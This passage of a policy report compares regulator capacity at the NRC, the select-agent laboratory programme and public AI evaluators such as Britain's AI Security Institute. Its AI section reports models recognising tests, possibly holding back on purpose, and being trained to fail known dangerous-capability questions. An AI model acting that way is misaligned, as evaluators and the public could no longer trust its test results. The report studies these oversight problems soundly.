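The NRC's leaders argue that they need fewer people because they have changed how the agency works. At the May hearing, Nieh credited the ADVANCE Act with saving the equivalent of 30 full-time staff in licensing and 40 in oversight, according to the committee press release *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, carried by EIN Presswire. Freedom Bunker reports that NRC officials told GAO new efficiency measures could reduce the agency's needs by about 300 full-time positions. The White House has proposed cutting 196 positions in fiscal 2027.

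So far the reviews have been fast. The NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor designed by GE Vernova Hitachi, in 14 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 36. Nieh described this as four months ahead of schedule. GAO reported that most of the stakeholders and NRC officials it interviewed "were not concerned" about the agency's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time. By spring 2026 the agency was again hiring more people than it lost.

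Crowell accepts that the NRC has been meeting its goals, but says it can because it is reviewing applications "pretty much" one at a time. He expects this to get harder from fiscal 2027, when the agency may have to handle several applications for different technologies at once. He also doubts that it has the right knowledge to review some advanced designs.

The BWRX-300 permit supports the NRC's claim that it can work faster. It is weaker evidence that the agency could handle a wave of applications, because the same staff might not be able to do four such reviews at once. The BWRX-300 is also a boiling-water reactor, a type the NRC has regulated since it was founded, whereas few of its reviewers have experience with reactors cooled by molten salt or liquid sodium. The length of a review also does not show whether the staff were efficient or overlooked something.

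The stakeholders' views deserve some weight, since delays would hurt developers first. But half of those GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff, according to Freedom Bunker. This suggests that many were companies with an interest in quick approvals, so their views are more reliable on timeliness than on safety.

GAO says it is "too soon to assess" whether streamlining has made up for the lost staff. The commentary fairly criticises GAO for not working out how many applications are coming, how many hours each will take under the new rules, and how many qualified reviewers that requires. A simple calculation shows that the agency's total number of employees is not enough to judge whether streamlining has made up for the losses either.

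### An illustration with six fuel specialists

The workloads and the number of specialists in this example are invented, but the 1,481 productive hours per employee per year come from the NRC's fee calculation.

Suppose that reviewing one reactor takes 40,000 staff hours. At 1,481 hours per person per year, that is 27 years of one person's work. To finish in 18 months, the agency needs 18 people, and four such reviews at once need 72. The NRC requested 315 full-time equivalents for all its new-reactor work in fiscal 2026, so 72 looks manageable, even though many of the 315 would have other duties.

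Suppose that 4,000 of the 40,000 hours in each review must come from reactor fuel specialists, and that the agency has six of them. Each can work about 2,220 hours in 18 months, so together they can supply about 13,330 hours, enough for three reviews (12,000 hours) but not four (16,000).

| Reviews at once | Total staff needed | Fuel specialists needed | Fuel specialists available |
|---|---|---|---|
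| 1 | 18 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 36 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 3 | 54 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 72 | 7.2 | 6 |

With four reviews, the fuel work would take nearly 22 months instead of 18. That delay is tolerable, but it would grow quickly if specialists left. If two resigned, the remaining four could finish only two reviews on time, and the fuel work for four reviews would take about 32 months. The agency's total staff would barely change, yet the four applicants would wait about 50 percent longer. Hiring 20 more civil engineers would not shorten the wait, because the agency would still have too few fuel specialists.

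The example could understate or overstate the strain on specialists. Fuel questions tend to arise at particular stages of a review, so specialists may be overloaded in one month and have little to do in another. But if all four applicants wanted to build the same reactor, much of the fuel work for the first would serve for the rest. Four different designs would strain the staff much more, which is why Crowell's warning about different technologies matters.

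### Contractors, reserves, pay and borrowed data

The quickest way to get more specialists is to borrow them. In the example, the agency could finish the fourth review on time if an outside laboratory supplied about 2,700 hours of fuel work. The Energy Department's national laboratories employ many such specialists, and an NRC performance report describes two laws meant to ensure that the agency can draw on the department's expertise when it reviews advanced reactors. A laboratory can also keep its specialists busy with research between waves, so the NRC does not have to pay them when it has no applications.

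Borrowing experts has limits. The Energy Department funds some of the reactor projects that the NRC reviews, and its laboratories also help developers, so the NRC has to check contractors for conflicts of interest. It also needs employees who know what to ask a contractor and can recognise a poor answer. If its last fuel specialist retired, it would have to accept the laboratory's conclusions without being able to judge them. And if only a few dozen people in the country understand an unusual fuel, contracts will move them between employers but won't increase their number.

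A standing reserve means employing more specialists than the agency needs in an ordinary year. At the NRC's 2026 rate of $337 an hour, a year of one reviewer's time costs about $499,000, including overhead. Two spare fuel specialists would cost about $1 million a year, or roughly $10,500 for each of the 95 operating reactors if their owners paid the whole sum. That is a small addition to each reactor's annual fee, which is already more than $5 million. A reserve large enough for every kind of work would be much harder to fund, because about 186 idle reviewers would push reactors' annual fees to their legal ceiling. Between waves, spare specialists could do research or help inspectors, which would also keep their skills fresh.

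The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC some of the powers it would need to build a reserve. According to PolicyRisk's *Commission Workforce*, the chairman may recruit people directly into special posts, which up to 210 people may hold at any time. Some of these posts may be for fixed terms of up to four years, but the NRC can fill no more than 20 of those a year. In the example, two extra reviews would need 36 people, so fixed-term hiring alone could not meet a sudden wave. An agency would have to start recruiting well before the applications arrived.

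The act also lets the chairman set pay for these posts outside the usual federal scale and award hiring and performance bonuses of up to $25,000 each. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had given 18 employees performance bonuses worth $335,000 in total, but had used neither the direct-hiring power nor the flexibility on pay. Officials said they had only recently finished a reorganisation and wanted to complete their workforce inventory before using either. That order is sensible, but the agency lost about 500 people while it waited.

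Competition from industry makes higher pay more urgent. Investors had put $4.6 billion into US nuclear start-ups in 2026 by the time of the Freedom Bunker commentary. Nieh said in June that companies were hiring NRC staff and paying them "far more than the federal government pays". The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse warned at the May hearing that the industry's revival could hurt the agency's recruitment and retention. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends more attractive pay along with faster hiring.

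NRC officials told GAO that it would be hard to justify raises for particular people without raising pay across whole job categories, which would probably mean higher fees for applicants. An extra $50,000 a year for 100 scarce specialists would cost $5 million and add about $2 to the hourly rate. The same raise for all the roughly 1,580 full-time equivalents who do the agency's direct work would cost $79 million and add about $34. Targeted raises are therefore affordable. Fairness is the harder problem, because a recruit in one of the higher-paid posts could earn more than the veteran who trains them. Higher pay would also do little to prevent retirements, which account for most of the recent staff losses.

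The NRC can also try to reduce the hours each review takes. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE* reports that in October 2026 the agency finished a rule letting applicants for commercial licences reuse analysis and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy and Defense Departments. If a developer has already tested its fuel in an Energy Department project, the NRC will not repeat the work. In the illustration, cutting the fuel work from 4,000 hours to 3,000 would let six specialists handle four reviews at once. However, the rule helps only developers whose designs have been through a federal demonstration.

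The NRC received nearly 140 comments on the rule. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. Some of the data might be classified, and a military or experimental reactor may operate under different risk and containment standards than a commercial one. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added wording to confirm that safety standards would not change.

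Reusing data from a sound fuel test is reasonable, even if another department paid for it. But the NRC's fuel specialists still have to judge whether the test was sound and whether the commercial reactor will expose the fuel to similar temperatures and radiation. When senators asked Nieh in May how the agency would assess the validity of such data, he did not answer directly, according to FedScoop. If the specialists are too few or too inexperienced to make these judgements, the agency will save time by trusting the other department's conclusions, and its review will have little of the independence the rule promises.

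For a shortage like the one in the illustration, a regulator would probably get the best value by keeping a small reserve of the scarcest specialists, paying them enough extra to stay, and using contractors to handle the peaks. A larger general staff would cost far more and could still have too few fuel experts. However, the NRC has not yet finished the workforce inventory it needs to choose which specialists to keep.

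## The small federal staffs that inspect select-agent laboratories

Taxpayer-funded regulators can also run short of specialists. The Federal Select Agent Program, which doesn't charge laboratories to register, needs inspectors who understand dangerous pathogens and how to contain them.

### Who does what

Congress created the select-agent programme in its present form in 2002, after the anthrax letters of the previous year. Two offices run it. The CDC's Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance (DRSC) covers agents that threaten people, such as the Ebola virus. The USDA's Division of Agricultural Select Agents and Toxins (DASAT) covers those that threaten animals or crops, such as the foot-and-mouth virus. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals, including anthrax. One of the two serves as each laboratory's lead office and handles its registration.

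The FBI screens the people who will have access to the agents by searching electronic records for anything that legally bars them, such as a serious criminal conviction or being in the country unlawfully. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The FBI identified 18 others that year whom the law barred. Each check is valid for three years. Inspectors have to judge whether a scientist works safely, because the FBI's check does not cover that.

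The annual report gives these figures for 2024. A "laboratory" here is a registered institution, which may have several laboratories on its site.

| | CDC office | USDA office | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories it leads | 193 | 37 | 230 |
| Laboratories it helps the other office oversee | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Inspections on its own | 119 | 24 | 143 |
| Joint inspections | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| All inspections it took part in | 172 | 77 | 196 |
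| Changes to registrations approved | 746 | 214 | 960 |
| Transfers of agents approved | 137 | 94 | 231 |

The USDA office is the lead office for only 16 percent of the laboratories but took part in 39 percent of the inspections, so its share of registrations understates its work. The CDC office also issues permits for importing infectious material, including 2,526 in 2024, according to CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance* (2026).

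New laboratories can wait years for registration. The programme had 15 applications in 2024, 12 of them from earlier years. It approved seven, including one from 2019. Too few staff may have caused some of these delays, but applicants can also delay their own registration by being slow to finish their buildings or paperwork.

### An inspection from start to finish

Inspectors visit a laboratory before it first registers and before each renewal, usually every three years. They also visit to approve new rooms, investigate compliance problems and check that the laboratory has corrected earlier faults. Some visits are unannounced.

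The lead office schedules planned visits through a secure online system, which also gives the laboratory a preview of what the inspectors will assess. The office already has a list of the laboratory's agents, rooms, staff and planned experiments. On site, the inspectors compare this list with what they find and examine the rooms, the safety and security plans and the records. CDC also conducts some inspections partly or entirely remotely.

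Back at the office, staff review their notes and documents, decide which rules the laboratory has broken, and give each breach a severity level. Where necessary, they consult the programme's leaders and lawyers to keep their interpretation of the rules consistent across laboratories. They then write the report and release it through the online system. If they find an immediate threat to health or security, they send the laboratory a separate notice within 10 business days.

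The laboratory corrects the faults and uploads proof. A laboratory with faults throughout its operations may propose a corrective action plan with its own completion dates, and the programme monitors its progress. If it declines to propose a plan, it has 30 days to correct the faults before it risks suspension or loss of its registration. The programme rarely suspends or revokes registrations. It did neither in 2024, when only two laboratories were on corrective action plans.

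The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports in 2025, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days. The average was 19 business days. In a summary released in June 2026, it attributed 19 of the 20 late reports to the government shutdown in autumn 2025. The other was one day late. Every report had been on time in the three previous years.

Prompt reports matter because a laboratory may keep working unsafely until it learns what is wrong. But promptness does not measure whether the inspectors found the important faults. An inspector who misses a serious fault has less to write up and less to discuss with the lawyers, so the report may well go out sooner.

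Inspections can miss a laboratory's mistakes for years. Over 12 years, a Defense Department laboratory sent nearly 200 other laboratories live anthrax bacteria that it believed it had killed. It needed a registration to hold anthrax, so inspectors should have visited it several times in those years, but the mistake went unnoticed until the Defense Department discovered it in 2015. To catch it earlier, an inspector would have had to ask how the laboratory killed the bacteria and how it tested that the method had worked.

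Since the programme began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and nobody in the general public is known to have fallen ill because of work with select agents in a registered laboratory. This is evidence that the laboratories are fairly safe, though it doesn't show how much the inspectors contributed. Twenty-two years is also too short to estimate the risk of very rare accidents well. By a standard statistical rule, an event that has not happened in 22 years could still plausibly have a rate as high as about 3 divided by 22 per year, or one every seven years, which would be far too many outbreaks.

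A direct test of the inspectors would be to send a second team to the same laboratory and compare what the two teams found.

### What reviews found about the inspectors

In the summer of 2015, Tom Frieden, then the CDC's director, ordered a 90-day internal review of the agency's select-agent office. According to the findings, published in CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* (the office's name at the time), some laboratories had reported that inspectors varied in their skills and approach. The reviewers recommended separating checklist items that inspectors can count or measure from those that need judgement. The office would then concentrate its training, and its coordination between teams, on the items that need judgement.

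The reviewers based this finding on complaints and did not measure how much inspectors differed. Laboratories are more likely to complain about a strict inspector than a lenient one. Still, they would gain little by inventing a complaint that inspectors differ, so it is more credible than a complaint that inspectors are all too strict.

The reviewers also found that 20 to 30 percent of final reports missed the 30-day target. They asked the office to plan how to recruit and keep enough staff, to assign severity levels to faults, and to find a way to score inspections by risk. The programme now assigns severity levels and publishes yearly figures on how promptly it issues reports. These changes make the programme more consistent in how it treats known faults, but they do not help inspectors notice faults.

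GAO examined both offices in 2017 and presented its findings at a congressional hearing that November. According to the hearing record, House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Concerns over Federal Select Agent Program Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens* (2018), both agencies had struggled to hire and keep enough people with the right expertise. Heavy workloads and frequent travel delayed inspectors' reports, and in 2016 the CDC took up to 224 days to issue some of them. The USDA office sometimes gave staff work outside their fields. The programme had hired more people and improved their training, but GAO still found gaps in both. It found a further conflict of interest, since both agencies run registered laboratories of their own.

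The two offices had no joint workforce plan. Without one, either office could lack an expert whom the other employed, or both could train staff in the same subject and leave another subject uncovered. GAO recommended a plan covering the needs of the whole programme. The offices were already seeking a contractor to write a joint strategic plan, but the contract did not include a workforce plan.

GAO also questioned whether inspectors spent their time on the greatest risks. Many of the 18 experts it had convened for two days were concerned about the hours inspectors spent counting vials and checking inventory records. A thief could take a tiny sample from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Representative Morgan Griffith, who chaired the hearing, said laboratories had described inspectors checking that a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. The recent serious incidents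 had involved safety, and nobody had reported a theft in well over a decade.

More recent figures fit this criticism. Laboratories reported nine losses of select agents in 2024. One laboratory later recovered the missing material, and poor record-keeping explained the other eight cases. But inventory checks may also deter theft, and reported losses don't measure how many thefts the checks prevented. GAO's strongest point is that the programme had never formally assessed which activities were most dangerous, so it could not show that counting vials was a good use of time. Regulators in Britain and Canada gave more attention to laboratories with poor records or riskier work.

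The CDC and the USDA accepted all 11 of GAO's recommendations and described what they were doing or planned to do about them. Officials said they lacked the tools to analyse inspection findings by risk and that a new database would help, but they gave GAO no plan or date for the analysis.

The programme has since taken some steps to focus on risk. One type of inspection now covers only the parts of a registration with the highest risk of "compliance issues". This only partly answers GAO, because a laboratory with untidy records may be likely to break rules without being especially dangerous. The programme has also shortened its list of agents. CDC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* explains that removing five lets the programme focus more on those that pose the highest risk. For a small staff, regulating fewer agents may be the cheapest way to free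 up experts' time.

### How many inspectors there are

The programme's headline statistics cover laboratories, inspections and people with access to agents, but not the number of inspectors or the cost of either office. The nearest official staffing figure is CDC's estimate of 464 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2026 for its whole preparedness account, which also covers emergency planners and others who do not inspect laboratories.

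The workload per inspector can therefore only be illustrated with assumed figures. If three inspectors each spent three days on site per inspection, the 196 inspections of 2024 would have taken 1,764 inspector-days. The illustration also assumes that each of those days requires two more for preparation, travel and writing the report.

| Inspectors in both offices | Laboratories per inspector | Days on site per inspector | Days on inspections per inspector |
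|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.5 | 88 | 265 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 59 | 176 |
| 40 | 5.8 | 44 | 132 |

The NRC's figure of 1,481 productive hours a year comes to about 185 eight-hour days. On these assumptions, 20 inspectors could not do the work, and 30 could just manage it, with almost no time left for the 960 registration changes or their own training. The real numbers may be quite different, but each departure will noticeably reduce the capacity of an office this small.

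The CDC lost about a third of its employees in 2025, according to the Emory Rollins School of Public Health (2025). That October, during the shutdown, more than 1,300 of its staff received dismissal notices. The agency soon withdrew about 700 of them, according to a union count cited by Fortune (2025). Consultant360 reports that officials rescinded the October notices in November. These figures do not show how many inspectors left, and they do not cover the USDA.

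The number of inspections is a better guide to what happened to the two offices than the number of reports. They issued 164 reports in 2025, but seven were for inspections in 2024, and reports on 12 inspections from December 2025 were still to come. That implies about 169 inspections in 2025, 14 percent fewer than in 2024. The shutdown limited both offices' operations for 43 days, or 12 percent of the year, so it could explain most of the drop. CDC also reported nearly 200 inspections in fiscal 2025, which ended the day before the shutdown began.

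The two offices therefore seem to have kept up their inspections through most of 2025. They may have done so with fewer or less experienced staff, which a count of inspections would not show. Figures for 2026 will probably not appear until mid-2027.

### Taxes instead of fees

The CDC office is funded from the CDC Preparedness and Response budget line, for which Congress appropriated $139 million in fiscal 2026. The select-agent work receives only part of that money, because the same line pays for the agency's emergency operations centre, import permits and the containment of poliovirus. To register, a laboratory submits a form and passes a review and an inspection, and the programme's description of these steps includes no payment. CDC expects only $2.2 million in miscellaneous user fees across the agency. The USDA office also depends on appropriations, as the shutdown showed.

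Laboratories pay no fees, so they can't put pressure on inspectors by threatening to withhold payment, and the programme loses no income if it suspends a registration. But the inspectors have to compete for money with everything else the government does. For fiscal 2017, CDC requested $5.3 million more for the select-agent and import-permit programmes, partly to increase inspections, while its request for preparedness as a whole was $2.8 million below the previous year's level.

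The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the preparedness account from $883.2 million to $489 million. Most of the cut would fall on grants to state and local health departments. The line that supports the inspectors would stay at $139 million, the same as in 2025 and 2026, but any pay rises would have to come out of it, leaving less for other expenses. The request would also reduce the account's staff from 464 to 396, but it does not show whether any of the lost posts belong to inspectors.

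Fees would protect the select-agent offices from such cuts less than they might seem to, since the NRC charges fees and was still subject to the hiring freeze and the resignation programme. Fees do make cuts less tempting, because the savings go mainly to licensees, whereas taxpayers keep all the savings from cuts to the select-agent offices.

Tax funding also does not grow with the work. If 50 more laboratories registered, the two offices would have to inspect them with the same money until Congress provided more. The number of registered laboratories has fallen, from 276 at the time of the 2017 hearing to 247 in 2019, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and 230 in 2024, which has eased the inspectors' workload. Under an NRC-style annual fee covering a fixed budget, the same decline would have raised each remaining laboratory's share by 20 percent.

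The laboratories would in any case be a poor source of fees. Federal, state and local governments run 42 percent of them, and charging those would largely move public money from one budget to another. Another 36 percent are academic, and the NRC already exempts non-profit educational institutions from its annual fees. The extra $5.3 million that the CDC sought for 2017 would come to about $23,000 for each of the 230 laboratories. If Congress exempted government and academic laboratories, the remaining 51 or so would each owe about $104,000, and some might give up their work on vaccines or diagnostic tests rather than pay.

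## What a regulator must be able to do to judge a frontier model

Inspectors would never have discovered that the Defense Department laboratory's anthrax was still alive by checking the inventory and the locks. An agency that licensed frontier AI models would also have to decide how deeply to examine them. Deeper checks require different staff and more help from the developer.

### Four levels of technical capacity

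The least demanding task is to read a developer's safety report critically. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all five attempts at a simulated cyberattack. A reviewer who knows some statistics would notice that a model that succeeds one time in four would still fail five times in a row about 24 percent of the time, and would ask for more attempts. The reviewer would also ask how long the developer let the model work, and whether the developer tested the version it plans to release.

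Choosing the tests takes more knowledge of the danger than of AI. A virologist knows which steps in growing a pathogen most amateurs fail at, and so can say which questions would show that a model offers real help. A developer that chooses its own tests may, even in good faith, choose ones that its model is unlikely to fail.

A regulator that runs its own tests does not have to trust the developer's results. To do so, it needs access to the model, computing power, and engineers who can build a realistic test environment and keep the model inside it.

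Finding a danger that the developer missed is the hardest task, because no list of tests covers it. Researchers have to guess where a model might behave dangerously and try to trigger that behaviour, and they will often find nothing.

| Task | What the developer must provide | Staff who do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Read the safety report critically | The report and the data behind it | Statisticians, engineers, auditors, lawyers |
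| Choose the tests | A description of the model and its uses | Specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| Run the tests independently | Access to the model before release | Software and security engineers |
| Find a missed danger | Deeper access, such as a version without safeguards | A few researchers as good as the developer's own |

### How the NRC checks an applicant's calculations

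Confirmatory analysis is a calculation or test that a regulator runs itself to check the applicant's. The NRC has done this for decades with its own computer programs, as the NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes from the reactor. US rules require the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The applicant calculates the highest temperature the tubes would reach, and NRC staff can calculate it independently. Two programs, SCALE and PARCS, calculate the power and heat of the core. A third, FAST, calculates the condition of the fuel when the accident begins, and a fourth, TRACE, models the water and heat as the accident proceeds.

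Suppose the applicant's answer is 2,050 degrees. If the NRC's reviewers get 2,080, they have good reason to accept the applicant's figure, but if they get 2,230, they have to find out why the figures differ. They can also vary the inputs to see which affect safety most, and concentrate the review on those.

A regulator can check a much larger organisation by recalculating only the results that matter most for safety. The NRC does this when it reviews a nuclear plant, while the applicant has to design the whole plant. The NRC's estimate for a full combined licence review comes to a year's work for about 57 people.

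The NRC's research office does this work with its own staff and through contracts with companies, national laboratories and universities, according to the agency's description of the office. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops MELCOR, a program that models severe accidents. The NRC had a second laboratory, Brookhaven, check Sandia's work. According to *Independent assessment of MELCOR as a severe accident thermal-hydraulic/source term analysis tool*, Brookhaven's job was to verify every released version and compare the program's results with those of more detailed programs and of experiments on damaged fuel. The NRC says partners in other countries also test its programs and identify errors.

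Some of this preparation began well before the current applications. *Sandia extends computer modelling code to advanced reactors* (World Nuclear News, 2021) reported that Sandia was adapting MELCOR to new reactor shapes, fuels and coolants.

An outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then questions the staff's conclusions. Congress made the committee a statutory body in 1957. Its part-time members, mostly experienced engineers and scientists, report publicly on major applications. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires.

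Confirmatory analysis is less independent when a technology is new. The NRC expects its calculations for new accident-tolerant fuels to be less certain than those for existing fuels because they will rest on less data. It has been getting some of that data from the Energy Department, an industry research institute and the companies that sell the fuel. If a company's measurements were wrong, the error could enter both the applicant's calculations and the NRC's, leading both to the same wrong answer.

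### The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, does something close to confirmatory analysis for AI models. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on the 7th. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the main test, an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The model had to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this.

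Mythos Preview made ten attempts and could read and write up to 100 million tokens in each (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word). It took over the network in three attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack the industrial part.

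Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports much better results for it and also includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
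| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a task, but not how reliably. At 95 percent confidence, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would give the newer one a lead this large about 18 percent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence that it had improved.

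AISI needed Anthropic's cooperation for both rounds of testing, because it has no power to demand access to a model. It also needed a lot of computing power, since ten attempts at the full budget would use a billion tokens on one simulated network. An evaluator may also need the developer to turn off a model's safeguards, because otherwise a failed attack may show only that the model refused to try.

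### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

A regulator can compare a calculated temperature with the limit of 2,200 degrees. No regulator has a comparable limit for AI, such as the number of successful attacks out of ten that would make a model too dangerous to release. There is also no agreed way to calculate real damage from a test score. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

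People who accept the same scores can therefore disagree about the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

AI tests also become too easy. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The longest task in AISI's main set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The difficulty ratings are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated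 the rest, and it has few human timings for the longest tasks.

METR, a research non-profit that measures AI models' time horizons for software work, said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator can still learn from such a measurement that a model is at least that capable, but not how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure, which may matter more for a licence.

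Models also change faster than reactors. An operator needs the NRC's approval to make a significant change to a reactor, but Anthropic had a stronger version of Mythos Preview within weeks. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A licence would have to specify the version it covers and how much further training would require a new test.

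Some models also recognise tests. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the model telling evaluators that it thought they were testing it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a safety evaluation can be misleading, a problem that does not arise when engineers test steel. The problem is less serious for the cyberattack tests when a model succeeds, because it cannot fake a successful attack. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, have had too few tokens or poor tools, or have held back on purpose.

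In one respect, AI is easier to test than a reactor. A regulator with access to a model can run it as often as its resources allow, whereas the NRC has to calculate what would happen in a meltdown because it cannot cause one as a test.

### What public evaluators have to work with

No public body yet licenses frontier models, but several test them. The UK and US evaluators, both funded by taxpayers, differ greatly in size.

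| | UK AI Security Institute | US evaluation centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of the UK institute's total |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary |
| Public test reports | Yes | None since June 2026 |

In June 2026, AISI also listed priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing and more than £15 million for research grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain would expand its public computing for AI research twentyfold by 2030. Public computers are useful for building tests and studying openly available models, but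 an evaluator of a closed model still usually depends on the developer's own servers.

The US body is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its $10 million appropriation is about 1 percent of the NRC's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million.

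For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to raise the budget of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*) to $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14 percent. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give the centre $20 million a year, although he told a House hearing in July that it would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

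More money would not give the centre more influence. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. In April the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

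By November the centre still had no permanent head, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear this could lead to findings being altered or suppressed. Others argue that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

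The best public evidence that a government body can find what developers miss comes from Britain's AISI. Transformer reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Claude Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found. This is better evidence of AISI's skill than of the US centre's weakness, because developers choose what goes into these documents and the US centre could not publish its own account.

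Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and draws on the EU budget, has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer that refuses access. The office therefore doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill, but it still needs staff who know what to ask for and how to use what they receive.

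### Paying people to leave AI developers, or not to join them

AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advertisement from July 2026, offers salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605 without changing the base grade. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level.

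At the July hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the experts the US centre needs could easily earn more at private companies. Some developers also pay their staff partly in shares, which a government cannot match.

The cost of closing the gap depends on how many people need the higher pay. Suppose a developer offers £435,000, three times AISI's highest salary. Paying that much to 20 researchers who now earn £145,000 would cost another £5.8 million a year, about 9 percent of AISI's annual funding. Doing the same for 100 technical staff would cost £29 million, or 44 percent. As with the NRC's fuel specialists, a government could afford to pay a few people with scarce skills much more, but their colleagues and the public would have to accept it.

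FedScoop reports that Kratsios preferred to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty". This suits AI better than nuclear regulation. NRC reviewers take a long time to train, so the agency loses hard-won expertise when one leaves after two years. Knowledge of how to test AI models goes out of date quickly, and a recruit straight from a developer may bring newer methods. However, hiring from developers creates conflicts of interest, and a centre that relied entirely on short stays would keep losing the staff who remember past cases.

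### Outside evaluators

Other organisations can build some of the tests, so the centre does not have to. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test from the private company Scale that is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so the centre needs chemists who can check that the questions are fair and hard enough.

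If a test's questions are public, a developer may train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the score will then overstate what the model can do. For a test of dangerous abilities, a developer might instead train a model to fail the known questions. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation platform that will grade models on data exclusive to it, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

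Independent firms and non-profits such as METR can run whole evaluations. The Associated Press notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted this kind of outside review, but that their companies can limit an evaluator's access or do without its evaluation. A licensing agency could avoid this by choosing the evaluator and making access a condition of the licence.

A draft bill from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have the US centre license private auditors and would require frontier developers to use one. The government would then need fewer testers of its own, but it would still need some to check the auditors by repeating part of their work.

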